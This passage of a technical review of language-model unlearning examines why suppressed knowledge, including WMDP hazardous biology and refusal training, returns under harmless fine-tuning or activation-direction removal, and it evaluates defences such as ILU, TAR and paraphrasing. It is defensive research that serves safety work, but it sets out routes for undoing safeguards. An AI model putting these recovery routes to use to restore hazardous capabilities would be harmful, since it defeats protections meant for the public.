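where η is the step size. The driving force comes from the training data. It is positive if the data push the model towards approved replies and negative if they push it towards revealing ones, and the kernel decides how much of the push arrives. The rebound force doesn't depend on which tokens the new data teach. Each training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next and lowers the others in proportion to how strongly the model had predicted them, so a model that is very sure of its approved replies loses the most.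 In the simplest case, where the kernel produces no side effects between different tokens,

rebound = −S·a + (1 − S)·b

Here a is the sum of the squared probabilities of the replies within the approved group, and b is the same sum for the revealing group. The sum is 1 for a group with one fixed reply and 0.1 for a group with ten equally likely replies.

Suppose S = 0.95 and there is one revealing answer, so b = 1. If unlearning has taught the model one stock refusal, the rebound is −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90. If the model instead spreads S evenly over ten approved replies, the rebound is −0.095 + 0.05 = −0.045, 20 times weaker. So unlearning should be easier to undo when the model has learned a narrow replacement for the forgotten answer.

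Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests with increasingly varied answers: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by another model, and the same refusals rewritten in ten styles. Then they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that has little to do with safety. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared from the same starting level of safety. This is the study's closest experiment to fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data. They present the result only as consistent with their theory, because nobody can measure the forces directly in models of this size.

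Huang and colleagues also found that a model can return to its old behaviour and still differ from the original model. They taught Gemma-2-2B to answer safely, then trained it on unsafe answers until its safety rate was back at the starting level. In one run, the geometric mean probability per token of the safe answers was about 25% in the original model and about 35% in the model that had gone through 1,024 steps of safety training and back. Models that had received more safety training also became safe again faster. They call this trace an imprint. By the same logic, unlearning may push S close to 1 but barely change the relative probabilities of the revealing replies, so later training could bring those replies back.

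The simplest case also shows that the rebound can't fully explain returning knowledge. If a multiple-choice question has one right option and three equally likely wrong ones, and the wrong options count as approved, then b = 1 and a = 1/3. The rebound then vanishes at S = 0.75, where accuracy is 25%, the level of guessing. By itself, the rebound would only even out the model's preferences among the options. It could lift a model that avoids the right answer up to guessing, but it couldn't restore a score of 60%. Any recovery beyond guessing has to come through the side effects in the kernel, which would have to link harmless text to the particular forgotten answer. Huang and colleagues expect related text to have stronger links of this kind, and *BLUR* (2025) finds more recovery when the new data overlap more with the forgotten material.

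Huang and colleagues limit their account of relearning to methods that change token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which excludes RMU because it works on activations. They also limit it to knowledge that the model acquired by fine-tuning, because the mathematics assumes that the kernel's pattern stays roughly stable, which holds for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining. These limits exclude most of the WMDP results, including nearly all of the largest recoveries, but leave tests such as TOFU and MUSE.

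Results within that range are mixed. Pronoun training restored almost all the exact wording of the BBC articles after NPO, but Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays mostly stayed lost after gradient ascent. The kernel account is consistent with both results if gradient ascent damaged the model's preference for the right birth year over other years and NPO left the wording intact, but it didn't predict which would happen.

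An older idea, which Huang and colleagues call the elasticity account, holds that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. This could explain why hazardous biology knowledge returns, since models learn it in pretraining. It explains the TOFU results less well, because TOFU's invented authors were not in the pretraining data. Reverting should have left the models knowing less about them, but Chen and colleagues saw the forgotten biographies return.

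### Telling the accounts apart

In the toy model, all these accounts describe the same process. The suppressor responds weakly to harmless text, training moves s back in the direction it came from, and a stronger suppressor takes longer to weaken (25 steps if s starts at 8 instead of 4). The side effect of ordinary text on the forgotten question is the product of the two detector signals, 0.2 × 1. In real models, which have billions of weights, the accounts can describe different processes.

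| Account | What should speed up the return | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger or suppressor | Training text to which the suppressor responds | Equal recovery from text that unlearning left completely undisturbed |
| Direction | Updates that point against the unlearning vector | Recovery that continues when such updates are blocked |
| Distance | A small edit | Equal recovery after edits of very different sizes |
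| Kernel | Strong side effects on the forgotten answers, and narrow replacement replies | Recovery that bears no relation to measured side effects |

The easiest experiment is probably to fine-tune an unlearned model as usual but subtract from each update the part that points back along the unlearning vector. If the knowledge still returned, the −0.41 would be a by-product of recovery and not its cause. Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge with LoRA, which already suggests that later training doesn't need to reverse the whole edit, although RMU changes so little that LoRA's small matrices might be enough to cancel it.

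A second experiment would move the unlearned weights in random directions, by the same distance as a fine-tuning run, and test the model after each move. If the knowledge came back, the suppression would be fragile, and the content of the harmless data would hardly matter. Recovery by rounding is a hint of this. But in the study of logical clauses, fine-tuning retraced the erasure almost exactly, as one would expect if the content does matter.

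To test the suppressor idea, researchers could switch off the neurons that *Erase or Hide?* identifies and measure how much knowledge returns without fine-tuning. They could then fine-tune a second copy on harmless data and check whether the same neurons weaken as the score rises. If the score recovered while those neurons kept their strength, training would have bypassed the suppressor, which the toy model doesn't account for.

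The suppressor and kernel accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that some harmless datasets will restore more forgotten knowledge than others. The suppressor account predicts that the most effective datasets are those the unlearned model has become worst at, relative to the original model. Under the kernel account, what matters is how strongly a training step on the harmless text shifts the forgotten answers, and this shift could be large even where the model's predictions are undamaged. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* provides some support for the kernel account, since it finds that text with similar sentence structure moves the weights in much the same direction as the forgotten text does. One could measure both quantities before training on a dozen datasets and see which better predicts their ranking.

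The small TOFU models would be convenient for this because they already have reference models, and the kernel analysis applies to the versions unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. Hazardous knowledge from pretraining would need separate experiments, and we have no prediction from the kernel account to test in that case.

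## Which harmless data bring back the most?

Text on the same subject as the forgotten material usually restores more of it than unrelated text, and early studies concluded that this was because of the shared subject. In February 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* challenged this conclusion. In its main experiment, fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten people brought back none of their names, while fine-tuning on questions about other people in the same wording brought back most of the forgotten names. This is good evidence that wording matters, but the experiment tested the names of only ten invented authors, and the evidence is mixed for knowledge that models learned in pretraining.

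### Public facts about a forgotten subject

The argument that data on a closely related subject bring back the most starts with *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), in which Hu, Fu and colleagues tried to bring back passages of a novel using public information about it. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to recite eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it unlearn them. Next they fine-tuned it on a short text by GPT-4 with general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their birthdays and wands. To test the model, they gave it the first half of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one.

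Unlearning had largely stopped the model from reciting the novel excerpt, but fine-tuning on general facts brought much of the recitation back, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The facts included none of the novel's sentences, so the wording must have come from the weights. In one failed attempt, the model continued with a memorized sentence from a different part of the excerpt.

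Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on hazardous knowledge. They picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the things each question mentions, and filtered out passages that gave an answer away. They then asked unlearned models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, or a variant of gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the average to between 1 and 1.7. Fine-tuning on the background text raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2, recovering about 85% of the lost score.

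These scores probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The unlearned models mostly wrote repeated fragments, so any fluent prose would have raised their scores. One answer that scored 6 was mostly a general essay about smart-home devices. The fine-tuning text was also built around questions from the test, so it was much closer to the forgotten material than anything a typical customer would use.

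Hu and colleagues' comparison of different texts is more informative. They took a model that had been unlearned with gradient ascent, fine-tuned it separately on each kind of text, and gave it the ordinary multiple-choice test.

| Fine-tuning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General background in German | 43.8% |
| General background in English | 47.8% |

Fine-tuning on gibberish restored none of the unlearned knowledge. The German text restored nearly as much of it as the English text, though the German shared little wording with the English papers in the forget set beyond technical terms and names.

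How much knowledge returns also depends on the form of the test. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Zephyr with RMU, the background text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, restoring 83% of the loss from the original model's 51.8%. The score for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, restoring 9% of the loss, because the model still mostly repeated a single token.

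### Two names that go together

Hu and colleagues suspected that unlearning leaves associations between parts of a text intact. Most forget losses average over the tokens of a text, lowering the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A model can achieve a low loss by making every part of a passage unlikely while still associating each part with the next.

One experiment used lists of common first names, some of which repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" several times. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to memorize the lists, then made it unlearn the lists of male names until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the forgotten lists, cutting each one off at Anthony so that the model did not see Mark in this step. They then gave it 100 new lists ending in Anthony and counted how often it produced the pair.

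| Times the pair appeared in the original lists | After 7 steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

As the model became more likely to write "Anthony", it also became more likely to write "Mark", and this happened faster when the original association between the two names was stronger. Hu and colleagues concluded that harmless data bring back the most when they correlate strongly with what the model has unlearned.

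A second version of the experiment used other fine-tuning texts. English text ending in Anthony restored the pair in every case, and lists of women's names restored it in 20% of cases. Japanese text ending in Anthony restored it in 9%, the same as gibberish, so including the linked word was not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues describe these results in terms of relatedness, but the form of the text could also help explain them.

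### Ranking data by subject

*BLUR*, a benchmark from the same research group, provides harmless fine-tuning data for three existing tests, ranked in three levels by how closely the data relate to the forgotten subject.

| Forgotten subject | Close data | Middle data | Distant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Text about the character himself | General lore about wizards and magic | Lorem ipsum |
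| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | The background text from Hu and colleagues | General college biology | Lorem ipsum |
| 200 famous people (RWKU) | Films and celebrities loosely related to them | Popular car brands | Lorem ipsum |

Lorem ipsum is mock-Latin placeholder text that designers use. The benchmark measures recovery with ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the new answer and the original model's answer, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original answer. A score of 1 means the model has reproduced the whole original answer.

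| Forgotten subject and method | Unlearned | After close data | After middle data | After Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
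| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Recovery follows the ranking by subject in eight of the nine rows. The exception is NPO on the famous people, where text about cars did slightly better than text about celebrities. With gradient ascent, the two were also nearly equal, although cars have nothing to do with the forgotten people. Lorem ipsum lowered all three scores in that group, so the benchmark's summary that every kind of data improved every score isn't quite right.

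### The same comparison with equal training

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two problems with this comparison. The three datasets differ in size, and the benchmark made a fixed number of passes through each, so the model received more updates from the larger ones. Recovery also does not rise steadily during training, so measuring it only at the end can miss a peak. In an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues on the books of TOFU's invented authors, the success rate fell from 40% after 30 steps to 20% after 60, as the model began to make up titles resembling the ones it was training on.

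The new paper therefore gave each set the same number of steps, tested the model after every step and reported the highest score. The advantage of close data then mostly disappeared. The middle data often did nearly as well, and so did Lorem ipsum on Harry Potter. But unequal size can't fully explain the original ranking, because on WMDP the close and middle data had received equal numbers of steps all along, and the middle data were ahead after two steps.

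The revised measure uses the best step, so it shows the worst that could happen during a run, but a customer receives the model as it is at the end. People also train for longer when they have more data, so the effect of dataset size is real, even though it has nothing to do with subject. The re-run shows that the earlier ranking was fragile, but it doesn't show what should replace it.

### Same person or same wording

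To separate subject from wording, the paper turned to TOFU. The researchers took a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned about all the invented authors and unlearned ten of them with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The test asked for the forgotten authors' full names, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They compared two sets of fine-tuning data:

- **Same-person questions** ask about the ten forgotten authors, but about things such as their genre or awards.
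- **Same-wording questions** ask for the full names of other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

The researchers measured the likeness of two sentences s₁ and s₂ with the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other:

similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / (length of the longer sentence)

"She was born in Rome." and "She was born in Oslo." differ by 4 edits out of 21 characters, so their similarity is 0.81. Turning "She left Rome." into "She was born in Rome." takes 11 edits, so their similarity is 0.48, even though both sentences are about the same city. The same-person questions had an average similarity of 0.2349 to the test questions, and the same-wording questions averaged 0.4513. Lorem ipsum scores about 0.18 against each of the three benchmark forget sets, so 0.23 is not far above the score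 for meaningless text.

An answer counted as correct only if it contained the author's exact full name. These are the results of one set of runs:

| Fine-tuning steps | Same-person questions | Same-wording questions | Reference model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The reference model learned none of the names from either set, so the names that came back after unlearning were still in the weights. Same-wording questions were also better at restoring the names with all three unlearning methods. After SCRUB, which had suppressed the names sooner than the other two, they restored every name. Two methods that teach a model to decline questions hid the names even sooner, and nearly all the names came back within a few steps.

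Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The same-person questions came from the forget set, which makes their failure more striking but also means that they aren't harmless data in the usual sense. They also name the author and ask for a fact, while the test gives facts and asks for the name. Language models often can't use a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned, which probably helps explain why the reference model scored 0% after reading all ten names. Same-wording questions train the model to go from a description to a name, as the test requires. The experiment therefore varies the task as well as the wording, and either could explain the result.

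### Stock phrases and names

The paper's explanation starts from the observation that the answers to the name questions are nearly all alike. Most begin with something like "The full name of the author is", and only the name changes. The researchers divided the tokens of each answer into template tokens, which make up the stock phrase, and keyword tokens, which make up the name, and compared how strongly unlearning had suppressed each:

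loss ratio = average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens

Suppose that after unlearning, the template tokens have an average loss of 12 and the keyword tokens an average loss of 3, a ratio of 4. Since the loss is −log p, the model gives a typical keyword token a probability of about 5% and a typical template token a probability of less than 1 in 100,000.

In the experiments, the ratio rose steadily as unlearning went on. The answers all share a stock phrase but contain different names, so unlearning damages the phrase most. A model writes from left to right, so if it can hardly begin the usual sentence, it never reaches the name at the end. Fine-tuning on other authors' names teaches it the sentence again, and it can then produce the forgotten name.

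The researchers tested this explanation by writing the stock phrase into the prompt. The unlearned model then completed it with the correct name in about 90% of cases, without any fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found the same weakness with Anthony and Mark. In both studies, unlearning had made both parts unlikely but had not broken the link between them.

### Knowledge from pretraining

All these results concern facts the model learned by fine-tuning, which may be easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining. The paper therefore includes two small tests on knowledge the model already had before fine-tuning.

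In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to unlearn Harry Potter from the base Llama-2-7B model, which had learned about him in pretraining, and tested it on ten trivia questions that all begin with "What is". Fine-tuning on paragraphs about the characters did little to restore the answers, although these contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Fine-tuning on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, strongly restored the answers. At times the model scored higher than before unlearning.

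Those higher scores suggest that the gain isn't only recovered knowledge. The basic Llama-2-7B wasn't trained to answer questions, so fine-tuning it on example answers would probably have improved its scores even if it had never forgotten anything. Fine-tuning the original model on the same trivia would have shown how much of the gain came from learning to answer questions.

The other test used part of a review article in the WMDP forget set, about two enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. The researchers unlearned it from Zephyr with gradient ascent, then fine-tuned the model on the article's sentences with the answers replaced by irrelevant words such as "kayaks" and "stalactites". About 24 steps almost fully restored the model's answers to five questions about the article. Fine-tuning on nonsense questions written in the style of the test restored much less. The researchers concluded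 that similarity to the text targeted by unlearning matters more than similarity to the test questions.

However, the altered sentences still name one of the enzymes and keep much of the original vocabulary. They are as close to the article in subject as a text can be without giving the answers, so the test can't separate the effect of subject from that of wording. It does show that a text can bring back facts even if it makes no sense.

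The best evidence against the syntax explanation is Hu and colleagues' German text, which covered the unlearned subject and restored nearly as much knowledge as the English version. The character-based similarity scores also don't transfer well between benchmarks. TOFU's same-person questions had a similarity of 0.23 and restored nothing, while WMDP's general biology text had a similarity of 0.21 to that benchmark's forget set and restored a good deal. Syntax measures based on parts of speech and sentence structure rank the two TOFU sets in the same order and select fine-tuning data that restore about as much knowledge. But on TOFU the three measures probably all select the same name questions, so their agreement adds little evidence.

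The choice of data also seems to matter more in short runs than in long ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning to convergence on any of six tasks undid RMU to almost the same extent, which one could not have predicted from the tasks' wording or subject. The syntactic-similarity study used short runs and left out RMU, so its findings may mostly explain which data bring back the knowledge fastest.

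The study doesn't seem to have a published replication or reply yet. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues trained unlearned TOFU models for one epoch on paraphrases of the forgotten biographies. Extraction strength hardly changed, going from 0.035 to 0.037 for RMU and from 0.085 to 0.084 for NPO. One epoch on the biographies in their original wording raised it only to 0.038 and 0.093, so the training was probably too short to show whether wording matters when the subject is the same.

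### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning acts mostly on stock phrases, one remedy is to remove the repetition first, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* calls syntactic diversification. GPT-4o rewrote each name question in the forget set in several ways, and the researchers discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. They then ran unlearning on the varied questions instead of the originals.

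| Measure | Original forget set | Paraphrased forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the same-wording questions | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Names returned when the prompt includes the stock phrase | about 90% | 30% at step 25 of unlearning, then 0% |
| Average score on real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Average score on world facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Average score on the authors to be kept | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Gradient ascent on the paraphrases made the model forget the names in fewer steps, and after 50 steps the same-wording questions no longer brought any of them back. The loss ratio settled near 1, so unlearning had suppressed the names as much as the phrases. The shorter unlearning also did less damage to general ability. Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B worked about as well as GPT-4o's, so they can be produced cheaply.

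The improved model still does poorly on the authors it was meant to remember. It gives correct answers about them an average probability of 0.06, up from 0.004 but still very low for facts it had memorized. The remedy has also only been tested against fine-tuning on the same-wording questions, which it was designed to resist. Someone could still fine-tune the model on questions phrased like the paraphrases, or train it for much longer.

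It also isn't entirely clear why the remedy works. In the paper's examples, the paraphrases change only the questions, and the answers keep their stock phrases. If repetition in the answers were the main problem, this shouldn't have helped so much, so the fixed wording of the questions may matter most. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set consists of scientific papers whose wording already varies a good deal, so a developer would probably gain less from paraphrasing them. Varying the questions still seems sensible, because Yang and Yeung found that forgotten facts can leak when someone asks about them in new words.

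### LoRA against full fine-tuning

When the researchers unlearned the authors by changing all the weights, the same-wording questions still restored more than the same-person questions, whether the later fine-tuning changed all the weights or used LoRA. LoRA brought the names back faster and more completely than full fine-tuning did.

This comparison is uneven because the learning rate for LoRA was 50 times as high as for full fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a higher rate because its added matrices start out contributing nothing, but full fine-tuning at a low rate for at most 47 steps may not have changed the model much. The result shows that LoRA is enough to undo unlearning, as Łucki and colleagues had already found with ten examples. Showing that LoRA is more dangerous than full fine-tuning would require comparing the two after equal progress on the harmless task.

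Hu and colleagues make a different claim about LoRA, that unlearning is easier to undo if the developer used LoRA for the unlearning. This is plausible, because training fewer parameters may leave more of the original model intact, but their results don't clearly support it. After unlearning with LoRA and gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the background text raised Zephyr's score for written answers from 1.67 to 5.2. When gradient ascent had changed all the weights, the score in their example rose from 1.27 to 6.2, but they don't specify which of their two models they used.

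## Can unlearning be made to survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Some remedies make forgetting last much longer under harmless fine-tuning, though the evidence for each is thin. The best-tested one adds a penalty during unlearning. In its developers' experiments, fine-tuning on six ordinary tasks brought back 9% of the hazardous knowledge, compared with 81% without the penalty, but an outside test of released models found a much smaller benefit. A model whose developers kept hazardous biology out of its pretraining data barely changed under harmless fine-tuning, but this approach can't fix an existing model.

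Many published defences target attackers who train on samples of the forget set. Such attacks are a harsher test, but they don't show what happens when a customer trains on harmless data. Other remedies have been shown to work only in narrow cases. Paraphrasing the forget set, for example, has so far protected only the names of invented authors.

### A penalty for leaving room to improve

Wang and colleagues, whose six fine-tuning tasks undid most of RMU's forgetting, proposed a remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), in the same paper. It is based on invariant risk minimization, which trains one model on data from several sources so that it relies on patterns that hold in all of them. The exact version of invariant risk minimization looks for internal features on which the same final predictor works best for every source. Because this is hard to compute, a simplified version trains the model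 as usual and adds a penalty for each source on which the predictor could still improve.

ILU treats a future fine-tuning task as one of these sources. It takes the unlearning loss of RMU or NPO and adds a penalty for an unrelated dataset D:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the loss on D as w changes, at w = 1)²

Here w is an imaginary dial that multiplies the model's output, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each training step goes like this:

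1. Compute the unlearning loss on forget-set and retain-set text, as before.
2. Run the model on a batch of examples from D, such as school mathematics problems with their solutions.
3. Work out how fast the loss on those examples would change if w moved slightly away from 1.
4. Square this slope, multiply it by λ and add it to the unlearning loss.

The dial, w, stays fixed. If w multiplies the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, which is the usual choice, the slope for one token is the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the score of the correct token. Suppose there are two possible tokens with scores of 2 and 0. The model gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the weighted average is 1.76. The slope is −0.24 if the first token is correct and 1.76 if the second is. On a dataset where the first token is correct 88% of the time, the slopes average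 to zero and there is no penalty. If it is correct only 60% of the time, the average slope is 0.56 and the penalty is its square, 0.32.

In this form, the penalty disappears when the model's confidence on D matches its accuracy. This condition is weaker than Wang and colleagues' goal of a model that fine-tuning would not change. Even if the loss has zero slope with respect to one scalar, it can still fall when training changes billions of weights, and ILU models still learn the new tasks.

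It is therefore not obvious why the penalty protects the forgetting. One possible reason, based on the toy model, is that a suppressor that disturbs predictions on ordinary text gives ordinary training an error to correct, and the penalty may reduce that disturbance during unlearning. The finding that later training runs almost at right angles to the unlearning direction describes the protection but doesn't explain it. A useful control would be to add the mathematics problems to the retain set without any penalty, because the extra data might account for some of the benefit.

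### One unrelated dataset is enough

A developer can't know what customers will train on, so a remedy that needs examples of every future task would be of little use. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the penalty on GSM8K (school mathematics), news topics and pronoun resolution separately, on all three together, and on the hazardous forget set. Every version preserved more of the unlearning than plain RMU did.

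Including a single unrelated dataset in the penalty also protected against later training on other tasks. With GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, in the penalty and RMU as the unlearning method, the average forget quality was 0.64 during later training on GSM8K and between 0.62 and 0.67 during training on the other five tasks, so the protection evidently wasn't limited to mathematics.

Using all three datasets brought no further gain. Wang and colleagues suspect that optimization is harder when the unlearning has to be compatible with several fine-tuning directions at once. Batch size may also matter, because they used 48 examples per step for a single dataset but only 16 from each when they combined three, which makes each slope estimate noisier.

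The penalty worked less well with the forget set than with mathematics because the forget set makes the two parts of the loss conflict, which unrelated text doesn't do. Unlearning raises the model's error on hazardous text, leaving a lot of room for improvement on that text. The penalty penalizes room for improvement, and one way for training to reduce it is to make the model predict the hazardous text well again.

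### How much forgetting lasts

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on hazardous biology. The original model has a forget quality of 0.36 and an MMLU score of 58.2%.

| Method | Forget quality after unlearning | Average during the six tasks | Recovered share | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 81% | 57.5% |
| RMU with ILU (GSM8K) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 9% | 57.6% |
| RMU with ILU (three datasets) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 10% | 57.4% |
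| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 31% | 56.7% |
| NPO with ILU (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% | 55.5% |
| NPO with ILU (three datasets) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 6% | 51.7% |

Adding ILU to RMU brings a large gain with no loss in general ability. The RMU model averaged 82.3% on the six tasks themselves with ILU and 82.4% without it, so a customer would lose almost no task performance. RMU with ILU also beat RMU alone at the final epoch, which matters because an average over a run can hide a late return of knowledge.

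The gain for NPO is smaller than it looks, because the ILU version had already forgotten more before any fine-tuning (0.56 against 0.52). That difference accounts for almost half of its lead at the end. Before fine-tuning, the ILU version still answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, so the unlearning that ILU preserved was rather shallow.

The penalty needs careful tuning because the forgetting doesn't last if λ is too small, and the model forgets less in the first place if λ is too large. Wang and colleagues report the second problem at values above 0.1 in one part of their paper, but in another they report tuning λ between 0.1 and 2.0, so a developer would have to search for the right value again.

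ILU also helped keep the BBC articles forgotten. Pronoun training restored almost all of their exact wording in the NPO model, but the ILU model's score for exact wording stayed at or near zero. On questions about the articles, the ILU model scored 48.7 and the NPO model 65.0. The reference model that Klochkov used, which had never seen the articles, scored 33.1 on the questions and 21.8 on exact wording. By that standard, the ILU model retained too much knowledge of the articles and suppressed their wording too strongly.

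A harsher test suggests that the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights. Fine-tuning the RMU model with ILU for one epoch on 60 samples from the forget set lowered its forget quality from 0.68 to 0.54. This undid almost half of the unlearning, while fine-tuning on harmless tasks had undone less than a tenth.

### Simulated fine-tuning

A more direct way to prepare a model for later fine-tuning is to simulate it during training. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) start from a model that has already gone through unlearning. The method repeatedly fine-tunes the model for a few steps, as an attacker might, and measures how much of the forgotten material the model can then predict. It uses this measurement to adjust the pre-attack weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. Another loss term keeps the model's internal activations close to their starting values to protect its general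 abilities. Most of the computation goes to the simulated attacks.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes less compute. It perturbs the model's activations during training in ways that tend to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave properly anyway. It does not simulate changes to the weights, so any protection against fine-tuning is indirect.

Wang and colleagues compared both methods with ILU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using NPO for unlearning and the same six tasks. The original model's forget quality is 0.28.

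| Method | Forget quality after unlearning | Average during the six tasks | Recovered share | MMLU after unlearning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 27% | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 18% | 57.8% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 5% | 58.6% | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7% | 57.7% | 118 minutes |

TAR and ILU made unlearning about equally resistant to later fine-tuning. With either method, the model answered about 30% of the biology questions correctly during that fine-tuning, compared with 39% after plain NPO and 72% before unlearning. TAR took more than five days, while ILU took about two hours. ILU still took nearly eight times as long as plain NPO, but little time compared with pretraining.

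LAT's advantage over NPO is only 0.03, smaller than the spread between tasks for the same NPO model (0.59 to 0.65). LAT's effect was clearest when the news-topics task was left out, since LAT scored 0.60 on that task and NPO scored 0.59.

TAR did much worse in image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to classifiers that had already unlearned 500 atypical pictures with other methods, and it added no resistance. The settings differ a lot, since these classifiers had to forget individual pictures and the later training used pictures they had already seen. TAR's success may also depend on how closely its simulated fine-tuning resembles the actual fine-tuning, in which case a good result on six tasks would be weaker evidence that it works on a seventh.

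### An outside test of released models

An informal independent test, published online without peer review, was less favourable to ILU. It fine-tuned publicly released Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, which had unlearned hazardous biology by different methods, on GSM8K. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

The RMU model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, a recovered share of 92%. With ILU, it rose from 34.0% to 57.8%, a recovered share of 61%. For NPO, the recovered share was 48% without ILU and 37% with it. ILU helped both methods, but far less than in its developers' experiments, even though the fine-tuning data was of the kind they used by default in the penalty. The MMLU score of the RMU model with ILU fell by almost six points, so recovered general ability can't explain its gain in biology.

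Several differences could account for the gap. Different developers made the plain RMU model and the ILU model, so the two may differ in more than the penalty. The fine-tuning may also have been stronger than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text, so a higher multiple-choice score for them may reflect only a shift in the probabilities of the four options.

The same test shows why MMLU is a necessary check. A model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term gained 28 points in biology, but its MMLU score more than doubled, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so much of the biology gain probably came from repaired general ability. Another model, trained to reply that it doesn't know, gained only five points. Its resistance is less impressive because its MMLU score had already dropped to 47.3% before fine-tuning and then fell further.

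The tester also tried to restore the knowledge without training, by removing one direction from the model's activations. This direction was the average difference between the activations of the original and the unlearned model on hazardous text. Removing it recovered 61% of the lost score in the RMU model with ILU and 57% in the plain RMU model. So ILU made the suppression harder to undo by fine-tuning, but not by removing this direction. The restored scores somewhat overstate the recovery, because fewer than half of the newly correct answers in a sample the tester read had an explanation that supported the chosen option.

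### Pushing the weights away

The two methods that Siddiqui and colleagues built to move an image classifier's weights far from the original ones are also remedies. One adds random noise to the weights, and the other includes the distance in the loss:

total loss = retain loss − μ × ‖θ − θ₀‖

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the original weights, and the positive number μ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. Training aims to move the weights as far as possible from θ₀ while keeping performance on the retain set high.

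Neither method uses the forget set. The model loses whatever the retain set doesn't maintain, including the forgotten pictures. The distance term resisted relearning on its own, and it also helped as a second stage after SCRUB or circuit breakers, where TAR had failed.

The tests did not include language models, and the method may be hard to transfer to them. The retain set for the classifiers was all the remaining training data, 49,500 images. For a language model, the equivalent would be its whole pretraining corpus without the hazardous part. If a developer used a small collection such as WikiText, pushing the weights away would probably also destroy much of the useful knowledge that the collection doesn't cover. Using the full corpus would take nearly as much compute as pretraining again.

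Unlearning took a noticeable amount of computation even in the small classifiers. The researchers gave every unlearning method up to 100 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the original training, although their own methods did well after a single pass. The classifiers also lost accuracy on new pictures, and a similar loss would matter more in a language model, which has many more abilities to lose.

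### Noise in the activations

Random noise doesn't always help. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* adds noise to the activations on retain text, not to the weights, and its models relearned faster from samples of the forget set. Those samples were hazardous text, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the noise also makes harmless fine-tuning more dangerous. It does suggest that it might, because training on cybersecurity samples also restored biology knowledge, so part of the recovery didn't depend on the facts in the training text. The noise also leaves the forget loss unchanged, so it has no obvious way to strengthen the suppression.

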